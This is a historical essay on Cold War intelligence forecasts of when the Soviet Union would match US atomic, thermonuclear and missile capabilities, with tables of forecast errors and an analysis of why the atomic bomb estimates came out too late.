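# Historical intelligence forecasts of how long rivals would take to match a technology leader

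## What a catch-up forecast is and how to tell whether it was right

A catch-up forecast is an estimate of when a rival will match the leader in an important technology. US officials wanted such forecasts for the Soviet atomic bomb from 1946, then for the hydrogen bomb and long-range rockets, and later for Chinese weapons. The forecasts mattered because a rival catching up could change US policy. The end of the US atomic monopoly in 1949 helped bring about NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending, as Burr (2009) recounts in a briefing for the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Governments and companies now ask how soon another developer could match the leading American developers of artificial intelligence.

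Early forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb varied widely. Houghton gives three in a 2014 article for the defense magazine War on the Rocks. US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project (the wartime US bomb program), predicted 20 years. President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

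### Leader, follower, milestone and lag

The leader is the first state or company to have a capability, and the follower is the one trying to match it. A milestone is the event a forecast is about, such as a first test, a usable weapon or a force of a given size. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a milestone and the follower reaching it.

A forecast needs to specify its milestone because countries usually acquire a technology in stages, and a forecaster can be right about one stage and badly wrong about another. The CIA's 1958 estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* gave one date for a Soviet force of ten prototype long-range missiles, a later date for 100 missiles and a still later date for 500. The analysts noted that they had picked the two larger numbers arbitrarily.

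Even with the milestone fixed, it is easy to run together three lengths of time. The present lag looks backward, to when the leader stood where the follower stands today. The time to match looks forward, to when the follower will have what the leader has now. The time to pass supposes that the leader has stopped, and runs until the follower has something better than the leader's last achievement. In symbols, let L(t) be the leader's level at time t and F(t) the follower's. Then:

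- the present lag is the number a for which L(t − a) = F(t);
- the time to match is the number b for which F(t + b) = L(t);
- the time to pass, if the leader stays at L(t), is the wait until F first exceeds L(t).

A follower's current lag equals the time it needs to reach the leader's current level only if it repeats the leader's path at the same pace. The time is shorter for a faster follower and longer for a slower one.

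A US report of June 1947, quoted at length in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), shows how a rival's present lag can differ from the time it needs to build a first bomb. The report judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942, which meant a present lag of four and a half years. But the Americans had needed only two years and seven months to get from their reactor to a bomb. At the same pace, the Soviet Union would have its first bomb in January 1950, the date the report gave as the absolute lower limit. Matching everything the United States had by June 1947 would, at that pace, have taken the full four and a half years.

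Passing a leader that has stopped is a different task from catching up with it. A follower that is catching up knows that the technology works, and Steury counts this certainty among the Soviet advantages, along with espionage and the information the United States published after the war. Once the follower has matched the leader's last achievement, it has nothing left to copy and may also lose interest. If the leader does not stop, a follower can reach every milestone two years late and never pass it.

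### Who made the US estimates

From 1946 to 1950, the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) was responsible for judging Soviet progress for the whole US government. According to Kuhns (2022), who edited a collection of its papers, ORE began in January 1946 as the Central Reports Staff of the CIA's predecessor, took its new name that October and closed in November 1950. Truman wanted one body to bring together everything the government knew, so that no attack would surprise the country as Pearl Harbor had.

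ORE never really managed this. Kuhns finds that it did much of its work without the other agencies and without all the information the government held. The military services and the State Department guarded their own judgments. Ray Cline, who helped produce the early estimates, recalled that when ORE did seek agreement, the process was interminable and most papers drew dissents.

A small group of analysts within ORE covered the atomic bomb. They were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. At the end of 1948 their branch left ORE and became a separate office of the CIA. By July 1949 a Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee was producing the half-yearly report on the Soviet bomb. A State Department cover note from that month lists the committee's members as State, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission,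 the civilian agency in charge of US nuclear weapons. All six organizations contributed to the last forecast before the Soviet test, though critics usually blame ORE or the CIA for it.

General Walter Bedell Smith became director of central intelligence in October 1950 and split the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) into three offices, according to a timeline in the CIA's *Directorate of Intelligence*. One of them, the Office of National Estimates, produced National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) until 1973. An NIE was formally the director's own judgment. The heads of the other intelligence agencies reviewed the text and could record disagreements in footnotes, but they could not outvote the director. Seven organizations took part in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), an NIE issued that March. The FBI abstained because missiles were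 outside its jurisdiction. A Special NIE (SNIE) dealt with one urgent question, as did the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), issued two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite.

### Earliest possible and most probable dates

US analysts often gave two dates, the earliest possible and the most probable. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a July 1948 memorandum to Truman from the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date at which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date.

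An earliest possible date is a bound, so it is wrong only if the rival catches up sooner. A most probable date is an ordinary forecast and can be too early or too late. Hillenkoetter attached no percentage to either date, so we can't tell how often a "remotely possible" date should come true.

The earliest date also served military planners. R. Gordon Arneson, who wrote the State Department note, explained that they used the estimates, put "a premium on being safe", and therefore assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly. A date for that purpose ought to fall before the event most of the time, so it does not show when the analysts expected the event.

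The missile estimates are also hard to score because their date labels changed from one estimate to the next. The October 1954 edition of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* gave "earliest probable" years, the first in which one trained unit could have a small number of missiles. These assumed that a steady Soviet effort had begun in 1948. "Earliest possible" dates, which assumed no major delays and the highest priority, could be one or two years earlier, or up to three for the intercontinental missile. A December 1955 supplement (CIA, 1955) gave "probable years" for the same event, and the March 1957 estimate went back to "earliest probable". For spaceflight, the CIA's 1958 estimate gave only earliest possible dates, and the analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could do everything on the list by those dates. Scoring each of those dates as a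 prediction would therefore count delays the analysts had expected as errors.

### Too late, too early, and the trouble with "underestimate"

A forecast is too late if the rival caught up before the predicted date, and too early if the rival caught up after that date or never did. The error is the predicted date minus the actual date, so a positive number means the forecast was too late.

The first Soviet atomic test, which US intelligence named Joe-1, took place on 29 August 1949. The forecast was wrong on either measure, too late by about three years and ten months if judged by its most probable date of mid-1953, and by about ten months if judged by its earliest possible date of mid-1950. Hillenkoetter used the smaller figure. According to Burr, he told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was one of "a few months" and that the CIA had not been taken by surprise. Senator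 Brian McMahon, who chaired the committee, then read out the mid-1953 date, and Senator Eugene Milliken called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The disagreement carried over into later accounts. *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019), an announcement carried by the History News Network, describes the bomb as arriving "one-to-four years sooner" than analysts had expected.

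Most writers describe such errors with "underestimate" and "overestimate", which is confusing because either word can refer to the rival or to the time the rival needs. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Rewards of Being Wrong*, American experts "badly underestimated how quickly" the Soviets could build a bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* says that even the lower guesses of physicists at the time "significantly" overestimated the time to a Soviet bomb. Both describe the same error, which is that the forecasts predicted too late a date. The abstract of the conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006) applies the words to the rival's progress, so an underestimate there also means a predicted date that was too late.

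In research on planning, "underestimate" has the opposite sense. Lin (2026) lists the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than it does, among the causes of the US military's optimism about new technology. People who commit it underestimate the time needed, so their dates are too early. A reader familiar with that research could easily misread a history of the Soviet bomb, where underestimating the rival means predicting a date that is too late. The terms "too late" and "too early" avoid this confusion.

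### What actually happened

Scoring a forecast also requires knowing when the rival actually caught up, and for many weapons the intelligence agencies did not know. The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* (March 1957) graded the missile estimate of October 1954. The committee, which included the agency heads, called the findings "generally valid" for several types of missile, but it had little firm evidence for most of them. It conceded that agreement between the 1954 estimate and its successor did not show that the earlier one had been right. It found too little evidence to judge the findings on submarine-launched missiles.

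Forecasts of first tests and satellite launches are easier to score. An atmospheric nuclear explosion leaves debris that other countries can collect, and a US aircraft picked up traces of Joe-1, the first Soviet nuclear test, over the North Pacific five days after the explosion.

Fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei such as those of uranium or plutonium, powers an atomic bomb. A hydrogen (or thermonuclear) bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of hydrogen. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a warhead between the United States and the Soviet Union. For this, US analysts assumed a range of about 5,500 nautical miles (about 10,200 kilometers).

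| Milestone | First to reach it | Next in this comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| First atomic test | United States, 16 July 1945 | China, 16 October 1964 | 19 years 3 months |
| First thermonuclear test | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 22 November 1955 | 3 years 1 month |
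| First satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |

The hydrogen bomb has two rows because the Soviet Union tested two different designs. The US test of November 1952 yielded 10 megatons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The Soviet device of August 1953, known in the West as Joe-4, had layers of fission and fusion fuel and yielded 400 kilotons, with 15 to 20 percent from fusion, according to Atomic Archive's *Joe 4/RDS-6s*. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion compresses and ignites separate fusion fuel, until November 1955. The lag is therefore nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test counts as the match.

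The Soviet Union, the supposed follower, launched Sputnik almost four months before the first American satellite, and the United States had to catch up. A country can lead in one technology while following in a related one, so "leader" and "follower" only make sense for a given milestone.

### Three views of the record

Historians and former officials have drawn different lessons from cases like these. Some think forecasters expect rivals to catch up later than they do. The standard example is the Soviet atomic bomb. The usual explanations are that the leader assumes a rival will need as long as the leader did, and that it underestimates the rival's industry and science. Groves, for instance, did not believe that Soviet industry could support the work.

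Another view is that forecasters expect rivals to catch up too early because their job is to look for threats. A chapter in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes how analysts of Soviet military power leaned toward the most plausible worst case, because underestimating the threat could lead to defeat, while they believed overestimating it would lead only to some unnecessary insurance. The main example is the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs. US estimates from 1957 to 1961 overstated how many missiles the Soviet Union was able to build and deploy.

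The remaining view is that forecasters get the date about right when they have evidence. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), point out that the CIA published two National Intelligence Estimates before October 1957 assessing when the Soviets could orbit a satellite. They quote Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Dwight Eisenhower, who did not think the White House had ever been caught by surprise, "even on Sputnik". A researcher who spent several years in government archives describes both overblown panics and genuine surprises about nuclear programs in an article for Good Authority, a political science site, which suggests that forecasts do not consistently err in one direction.

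The views differ most over what happens when evidence is thin. If forecasters generally predict that rivals will catch up later than they do, thin evidence should push their forecasts later, because they rely instead on their own country's experience and their doubts about the rival. If they generally predict catch-up too early, thin evidence should push their forecasts earlier, because they err on the side of caution. If accuracy depends mainly on the evidence, errors should occur in both directions and shrink as the evidence improves.

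## The view that forecasters expect rivals too late: the Soviet atomic bomb

The US estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb are the best evidence for the view that forecasters expect rivals too late. Over three years, American intelligence agencies repeatedly forecast when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. They had few facts to go on, and every date they named fell after the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Most of the generals, scientists and journalists who made their own forecasts also named dates that were too late.

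### The official estimates, 1946 to 1949

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) made the first official forecast on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of ORE 3/1, a short paper on several Soviet weapons programs. Its analysts expected the Soviet Union to bring an atomic bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, and to have a stockpile by 1956. They warned that such projections were "at best educated guesswork", as Steury notes.

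The earliest date in that range was four months after the actual test. The June 1947 report came equally close, with a lower limit of January 1950. But on 15 December 1947 ORE gave later dates, reporting that it was doubtful the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953 and "almost certain" that they could not do so before 1951. It added that nobody could estimate a probable date.

Less than seven months after saying they could not estimate a probable date for the first Soviet bomb, the analysts gave one. The CIA memorandum of 6 July 1948 put the bomb most probably in mid-1953 and in mid-1950 at the earliest. Yet Hillenkoetter wrote in it that nothing learned since December required a change in the argument. The one substantial discovery he reported was that the Soviet Union had more uranium than the analysts had thought. This led them to raise their forecast of the Soviet stockpile in 1955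 to at most 20 bombs if the first bomb came in 1953, or at most 50 if it came in 1950. Hillenkoetter did not explain why the earliest date had moved from 1951 to mid-1950, or why the analysts could now estimate a probable date.

Steury concludes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate" as the analysis went on. This is clearly true of the expected date. The middle of the 1946 range was the start of 1952, and by 1948 the analysts had settled on mid-1953. The pattern is less clear for the earliest date, which moved from January 1950 to 1951 and then partway back.

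After July 1948 the forecast dates did not change. About six months later, the CIA reported that the available information did not allow a reappraisal. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's report of 1 July 1949 kept mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb, even though the committee's evidence had improved. In his State Department cover note, R. Gordon Arneson called the report the first estimate in which reliable intelligence supported what had been educated guesses. The agencies now had proof of a large Soviet program to make heavy water, which certain reactors need to turn uranium into plutonium, and signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting the plutonium.

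The committee reasoned that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Reactors can also use graphite, and although the agencies had not picked up even a rumor of Soviet graphite of the necessary purity, the committee did not rule it out and so kept the earlier date of mid-1950. After the test, analysts worked backward from the explosion and inferred in the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) that at least one Soviet production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. That would mean the Soviets had been making plutonium for about nine months when the committee reported.

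An Air Force intelligence paper of 13 July 1949 gave the same dates, and so did a report that the CIA distributed on 24 August, five days before the explosion. ORE repeated its mid-1953 forecast as late as 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. Burr attributes this to ORE's analysts having little contact with scientific intelligence.

Other parts of the government already had evidence of a Soviet test when ORE reissued its forecast on 20 September. Debris that a US aircraft collected on 3 September had set off the 112th alert from the US detection network. The previous 111 had come from natural events such as earthquakes. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, which also included volcanoes and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. More flights, rainwater samples and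 laboratory work confirmed that it was an atomic explosion. A panel of scientists wrote to the Air Force chief of staff in support of the finding on 20 September, and Truman announced it on 23 September.

British intelligence did no better. Steury gives the British forecast as January 1951, but that was only the fastest case, which assumed that the Soviet project would move as fast as the American and British ones had. *The Cold War, the JIC and British Signals Intelligence, 1948* (Aldrich and Coleman, 1989) quotes the July 1948 report of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepared assessments for Britain's military chiefs. The committee thought slower Soviet progress would probably delay the first bomb by about three years, to January 1954. That date was half a year further off than the American forecast. The committee repeatedly described its intelligence on the subject as "very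 scanty".

### What scientists, generals and politicians predicted

Private forecasts varied far more than official ones. Michael Gordin, the historian who wrote the Asterisk article on these predictions, collected many of them and found that Groves gave three different ranges within about two months.

On 28 September 1945 Groves told a War Department meeting that the Soviets would need three years for the science, if they had efficient management and German help. The industrial problems would take five years of major effort, or seven to ten at a normal peacetime pace. If the scientific and industrial work overlapped, his faster estimate put a Soviet bomb in September 1950, close to the earliest date the CIA later gave. On 9 October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried and how much secrecy it gave up. On 29 November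 he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, and "more likely the latter".

Groves had consulted the companies that built the American plants, and their executives also gave different estimates. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how four of them discussed Soviet industry at a meeting on 1 June 1945. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates the uranium needed for a bomb by forcing uranium gas through very fine barriers. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought they could have an electromagnetic separation plant fully working in as little as three years if they used German scientists. Walter Carpenter of DuPont thought a plutonium plant like Hanford would take them "at least four or five years", assuming the Soviets already had the basic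 plans.

These estimates were for different plants, and a country needs only one of them to make a bomb. The Soviets tested a plutonium bomb, which requires a plant like Carpenter's, four years and three months after the meeting. Carpenter's figure was a minimum for the plant alone, so he may well have expected the bomb to take longer. Still, Groves heard an estimate close to the actual time and relied on the longer ones. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in under a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered.

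Several physicists expected a shorter wait. Leo Szilard, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the wait might be six years. In a 1946 article, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz compared countries' motives, scientists, technology, starting points and access to uranium, and concluded that several countries could build atomic weapons within five years, or by about 1951.

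By 1948 some of the best-informed scientists sounded less worried. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's Chicago laboratory, told a reporter that the Soviets would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they took until 1970. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that the Soviets would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". He called this "a bad guess" when reminded of it in 1954. According to Defense Secretary James Forrestal, Vannevar Bush, the chairman of the military's research board, thought the Soviets had the scientific knowledge for a bomb but lacked the industry. Time reported that Forrestal would not give a date.

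In November 1948, William Laurence, a journalist who had reported on the Manhattan Project from the inside, predicted that the Soviets would need about four more years to build an atomic bomb. An engineer writing in *Look* magazine that year predicted they would have one in 1954, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), a short notice of Gordin's book.

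Senator Arthur Vandenberg was the only one of these forecasters to name a date that was too early. In December 1945 he wrote that the Soviets could work out the science "in perhaps two years". A few months later he decided that the American secret would last no more than five years, which was correct.

The table compares the main forecasts with the date of the first Soviet test, 29 August 1949. For forecasts given as a number of years, the error is calculated by counting those years from the date of the forecast.

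| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb expected | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves | In 7 to 10 years, at a peacetime pace | 3 years 1 month to 6 years 1 month too late |
| October 1945 | Groves | In 5 to 20 years | 1 year 1 month to 16 years 1 month too late |
| October 1945 | Szilard | In 6 years | 2 years 2 months too late |
| November 1945 | Groves | In 15 to 20 years | 11 years 3 months to 16 years 3 months too late |
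| December 1945 | Vandenberg | In 2 years | 1 year 9 months too early |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | About 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| October 1946 | ORE | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months to 4 years 4 months too late |
| May 1948 | Compton | In at least 4 years | At least 2 years 8 months too late |
| July 1948 | CIA, earliest date | Mid-1950 | 10 months too late |
| July 1948 | CIA, most probable date | Mid-1953 | 3 years 10 months too late |
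| July 1948 | JIC, fastest case | January 1951 | 1 year 4 months too late |
| July 1948 | JIC, expected case | January 1954 | 4 years 4 months too late |
| November 1948 | Laurence | In about 4 years | 3 years 2 months too late |

Far more of the forecasts in the table were too late than too early, but the errors were not independent, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The American and British agencies both projected from their own countries' experience and made similar assumptions about Soviet uranium, and three of the rows are forecasts by Groves.

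### Secret access and the sliding five years

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates, and that less informed people came closer to the truth. The clearest example is Groves, who knew more about the American project than anyone. Compton and Oppenheimer also fit this pattern.

The pattern has exceptions. Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, gave one of the shorter estimates, and Laurence, a journalist, predicted the same year as Compton. Timing also complicates the comparison, because Szilard, Bethe and Seitz made their forecasts in 1945 and 1946, while Compton and Oppenheimer made theirs in 1948. A dozen forecasts are too few to separate the effect of secret knowledge from the effect of when the forecast was made.

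The forecasts seem to have become less accurate as the first Soviet test approached, when they should have improved. Szilard predicted six years when the test was just under four years away, and Laurence predicted four years when it was less than ten months away. Gordin's explanation is that "five years" gradually came to mean five years from whenever the speaker was talking. People who had said it in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949.

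The official estimates moved later in the same way until mid-1948. In October 1946 the middle of ORE's range was a little over five years off, and in July 1948 the most probable date was still five years off. Over those 20 months, the actual time left before the first Soviet test fell from 34 months to 14. This is stronger evidence that forecasters expect rivals too late than any single wrong date, because the analysts had nearly two years to correct their estimate and instead moved it later.

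The Air Force may have done better than the other agencies. Marginal Revolution says it was the only institution to get the date right. That is hard to reconcile with a paper of 13 July 1949 in the Air Force's own intelligence files, which gave the same dates as everyone else's, mid-1950 and mid-1953. But Gordin says that the Air Force favored earlier dates and the Navy later ones, as suited their interests. Some Air Force officers may therefore have expected a bomb sooner than the paper they shared with the other agencies suggests.

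### Hillenkoetter's defense

Others also measured the error from mid-1950, as Hillenkoetter did. Five days before he testified on 17 October 1949, General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a speech in Ohio that the explosion had come several months before the chiefs' earliest estimates (New Zealand Press Association, *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States*). In a memorandum of 25 October, the CIA compared the test only with the mid-1950 date, although ORE had repeated the mid-1953 date five weeks earlier in a memorandum with the same title.

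This defense has some merit for military planning. The planners preferred safe assumptions, which puts their expectations closer to 1950 than to 1953, and Bradley's remark is consistent with that. The detection network is further evidence that some officials took the possibility of an early bomb seriously. General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered it built in September 1947, and it was running routinely by the spring of 1949, a year before the earliest official date for a Soviet bomb.

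Marginal Revolution, however, reports that the Joint Chiefs predicted the mid- to late 1950s. The two accounts may refer to different milestones. The Press Association's *U.S. Defence Against Atomic Attack* reports that, in the same speech, Bradley mentioned a separate estimate of when the Soviets would have enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war, but did not disclose the date.

The defense is much weaker as a judgment of the analysts. Hillenkoetter had called even a mid-1950 bomb only remotely possible, so the CIA had treated a bomb in August 1949 as practically out of the question. In December 1947 its analysts had been almost certain that there would be no bomb before 1951, and they were wrong by sixteen months. Bad luck can explain missing a most probable date by years, but forecasters were too sure of themselves if the event came before their earliest date.

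Some of Hillenkoetter's listeners drew that conclusion. Burr quotes Senator Eugene Milliken, who complained that the country had lacked an adequate intelligence organization and that Hillenkoetter gave no assurance it would have one in future. Representative Chester Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. But Hillenkoetter had already received a harsher judgment from Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence and had written to him on 29 September of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating the Soviet bomb.

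A better argument for the analysts is that ORE 3/1 forecast a bomb at the stage of production, which could mean regular manufacture. The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, according to Burr. On that reading, ORE 3/1, the first and least confident of the official forecasts, was correct. The argument does not apply to the July 1948 estimate, in which Hillenkoetter explicitly gave dates for the first bomb.

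### Why a forecast event was still a shock

The other defense, made by the physicist Herbert York, is that the experts had been right from the beginning. York, who later directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that at the end of the war most American atomic scientists expected the Soviets to need four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one.

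If York is right about what most scientists thought, their forecast was excellent. Four to five years after the American test of July 1945 would be July 1949 to July 1950. But the forecasts scientists recorded at the time were somewhat later. Szilard's works out to October 1951, and Bethe and Seitz's to about 1951. Scientists may have been bolder in private, or York may have remembered the better guesses more easily once he knew the answer. Either way, the physicists were much closer than Groves.

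Yet York also recalls that nearly everyone, including most officials and members of Congress, treated the test as a great surprise. He suggests that many had forgotten the early estimates or had never known them, and that a Soviet bomb did not fit their picture of a technologically backward country. According to Houghton, Truman wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed something so complicated.

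The official record also suggests a simpler reason. By 1949 the government had replaced the scientists' correct 1945 estimate with an incorrect one of its own. An official who read the latest report that August would have read that the Soviets would most probably have a bomb in four years.

Many Americans also wrongly believed that the Soviets had started atomic work only after the war. According to Time, a report by the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, attributed the astonishment at the Soviet bomb to this belief and found that Soviet work had started at about the same time as the American work. To people who assumed a 1945 start, the Soviets seemed to have matched the Manhattan Project from nothing in four years.

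Soviet statements did not help either. In November 1947, nearly two years before the test, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov declared that the secret of the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". Gordin points out that it suited the Soviets to claim a bomb before they had one, since the claim might deter an American attack. It was therefore reasonable for Americans to discount such hints.

The Federation of American Scientists' *USSR and the Bomb*, published in the group's newsletter soon after Truman's announcement, described one camp for whom the explosion was "very much to be expected" and another that wanted bigger bombs and a larger air force. Intelligence officers quickly revised their view of the Soviet Union. By early October 1949, the Air Force estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return home. Burr notes that this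 estimate had little to do with the actual situation in the Soviet Union.

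## Why the atomic bomb estimates came out too late

The CIA's forecast of July 1948 contained two errors. Its earliest date was about ten months too late, and the analysts then added three years for delays that never happened. Historians and former officials have proposed at least six causes, which don't all explain the same error. Some are likely to mislead forecasters again because they push a forecast later almost every time, while others only make it less reliable, so it could be too early or too late.

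### The American project as a timetable

ORE 3/1 lists American experience as one basis for its estimate, alongside Soviet science and industry and the record of German scientists under Soviet control. Steury argues that this experience, however sound as science, was a poor guide to how long the Soviet project would take. A timeline based on it left out the effects of espionage, published information, German specialists and the Soviets' certainty that a bomb would work.

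*The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton's (2013) dissertation on American atomic intelligence, describes a memorandum that 300 Los Alamos scientists signed in September 1945. They advised the government against using the American project to estimate how long another country would need. The United States had taken six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a bomb, but a country that knew the bomb worked could skip much of the laboratory work.

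Yet the American pace would have given almost exactly the right date if analysts had counted from the start of the first Soviet reactor. The Americans took two years, seven months and two weeks to go from their first reactor to their first test. The first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Day 1946, according to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a 1973 memoir by Henry Lowenhaupt, who tracked the Soviet project for the Manhattan Project and then for the CIA. Adding the American interval to that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test.

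The analysts thought the Soviet reactor had started in mid- to late 1947. Lowenhaupt calls this belief crucial to their earliest date, and adding the same interval to that start does give early or mid-1950. Most of the ten-month error therefore came from dating the reactor's start too late.

The other three years came from treating the American pace as the worst case, the fastest the Soviets could possibly go. Lowenhaupt recalls that the engineers who ran his section liked to work out the minimum time for a job and then estimate the likely slippage. The minimum was reasonable, since no country has ever built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project took, as Michael Gordin points out in Asterisk. But the analysts counted the Soviets' handicaps and gave almost no weight to the help the Soviets had, which seems to have roughly offset those handicaps.

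### What the help was worth

ORE did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the Manhattan Project. Steury finds the same view in a CIA estimate of July 1950. Five months earlier, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had confessed to passing secrets to the Soviets. Groves knew more about Soviet spying than the other forecasters, but Gordin thinks he did not consider it either.

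James Rafferty of Union Carbide, one of the industrialists Groves consulted in 1945, estimated that the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, or three if they had all the necessary information. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, they tested a bomb with uranium from such a plant in 1951, about six years after Rafferty's estimate. Lowenhaupt also writes that when Western analysts questioned German scientists who had worked on Soviet gaseous diffusion, they found the scientists' formulas familiar. The formulas came from Fuchs's wartime papers.

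But that evidence concerns uranium separation, and the 1949 bomb used plutonium. Houghton argues that stolen information could not replace competent Soviet scientists or make up for weak industry. Discussing Houghton's later book, *The Nuclear Spies*, the political scientist Galen Jackson replies that Houghton plays down the value of the stolen information (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*). Neither says how many months the information saved on the first bomb.

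The German specialists' contribution was uneven. By the end of 1945 the Soviets had recruited well over a hundred German technicians for atomic work. Nikolaus Riehl's group made uranium metal on a production scale at Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow, and Riehl received a Stalin Prize. Other groups achieved less. On the Black Sea coast, several studied separation methods that the Soviets never adopted, another group failed to build a new type of reactor, and a search for uranium near Tashkent found little.

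Published information probably mattered least. After the test, many Americans blamed the Smyth Report, the government's account of the Manhattan Project, released in August 1945. Groves thought ten graduate students with good supervision could have compiled the report in little time. James Conant, a senior official in the wartime research program, put the time at under three months. Both men had supported its release and had reason to play down the damage, but the report gave no construction details or manufacturing processes.

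Leaving out a follower's help nearly always makes a forecast too late, because extra information and skilled recruits rarely slow a project down.

### Uranium and the Bitterfeld calcium

The analysts knew about the Germans but discounted them because they, like the British Joint Intelligence Committee, thought the Soviets had too little uranium for outside help to matter.

This confidence owed much to Groves. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to take control of uranium supplies, and under Groves it came to hold 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. But few people had looked for uranium before the war, when its main use was as a yellow pigment. The best ore in Western hands was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. According to Houghton, Groves did not understand that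 the Soviets could use such poor ore, although it took longer to refine.

The Americans also restricted exports of useful equipment, such as vacuum pumps, from April 1946. In a report of March 1948, the CIA assumed that these controls were working and that Soviet atomic plants were short of equipment. Steury thinks this belief in Soviet isolation probably explains why ORE's forecasts slipped to 1953. Lowenhaupt, who had helped apply the controls, was later unsure whether they had slowed the Soviets at all.

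The best evidence against this view came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant reported that it had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium a day for the Soviets. Within weeks the analysts learned that the Soviets wanted 30 tons a month of exceptionally pure, distilled calcium. Manufacturers can use pure calcium to turn uranium compounds into metal for reactors, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

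The analysts looked hard for a use for so much distilled calcium other than making uranium, and found none. American industry used only three to five tons of calcium a year outside atomic work. Bitterfeld had supplied calcium for radio tubes and railroad bearings during the war, but German industry had never needed that much distilled calcium.

In June 1947 the analysts inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, about the same as two of the American reactors at Hanford. They estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in reserves, which would have lasted less than four years at 60 tons a month. They concluded that the Soviets could not support a project of that size and that it was not going well.

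Analysts could also have read the calcium order as a sign that the Soviets had more uranium than prewar geological surveys suggested. The Soviet officials who ordered the calcium presumably knew their uranium supply better than analysts relying on those surveys. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals of which Western intelligence had no direct evidence.

More evidence followed, but the analysts never fully resolved the conflict. A source inside the Bitterfeld plant supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium sent to Elektrostal in July 1947. By the end of the year, an American laboratory had confirmed that the plant's calcium was pure enough for reactor fuel. By Lowenhaupt's account, the calcium stockpile in mid-1949 could have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal. Judging by the ore figures, however, 850 tons was probable and 1,320 tons was possible.

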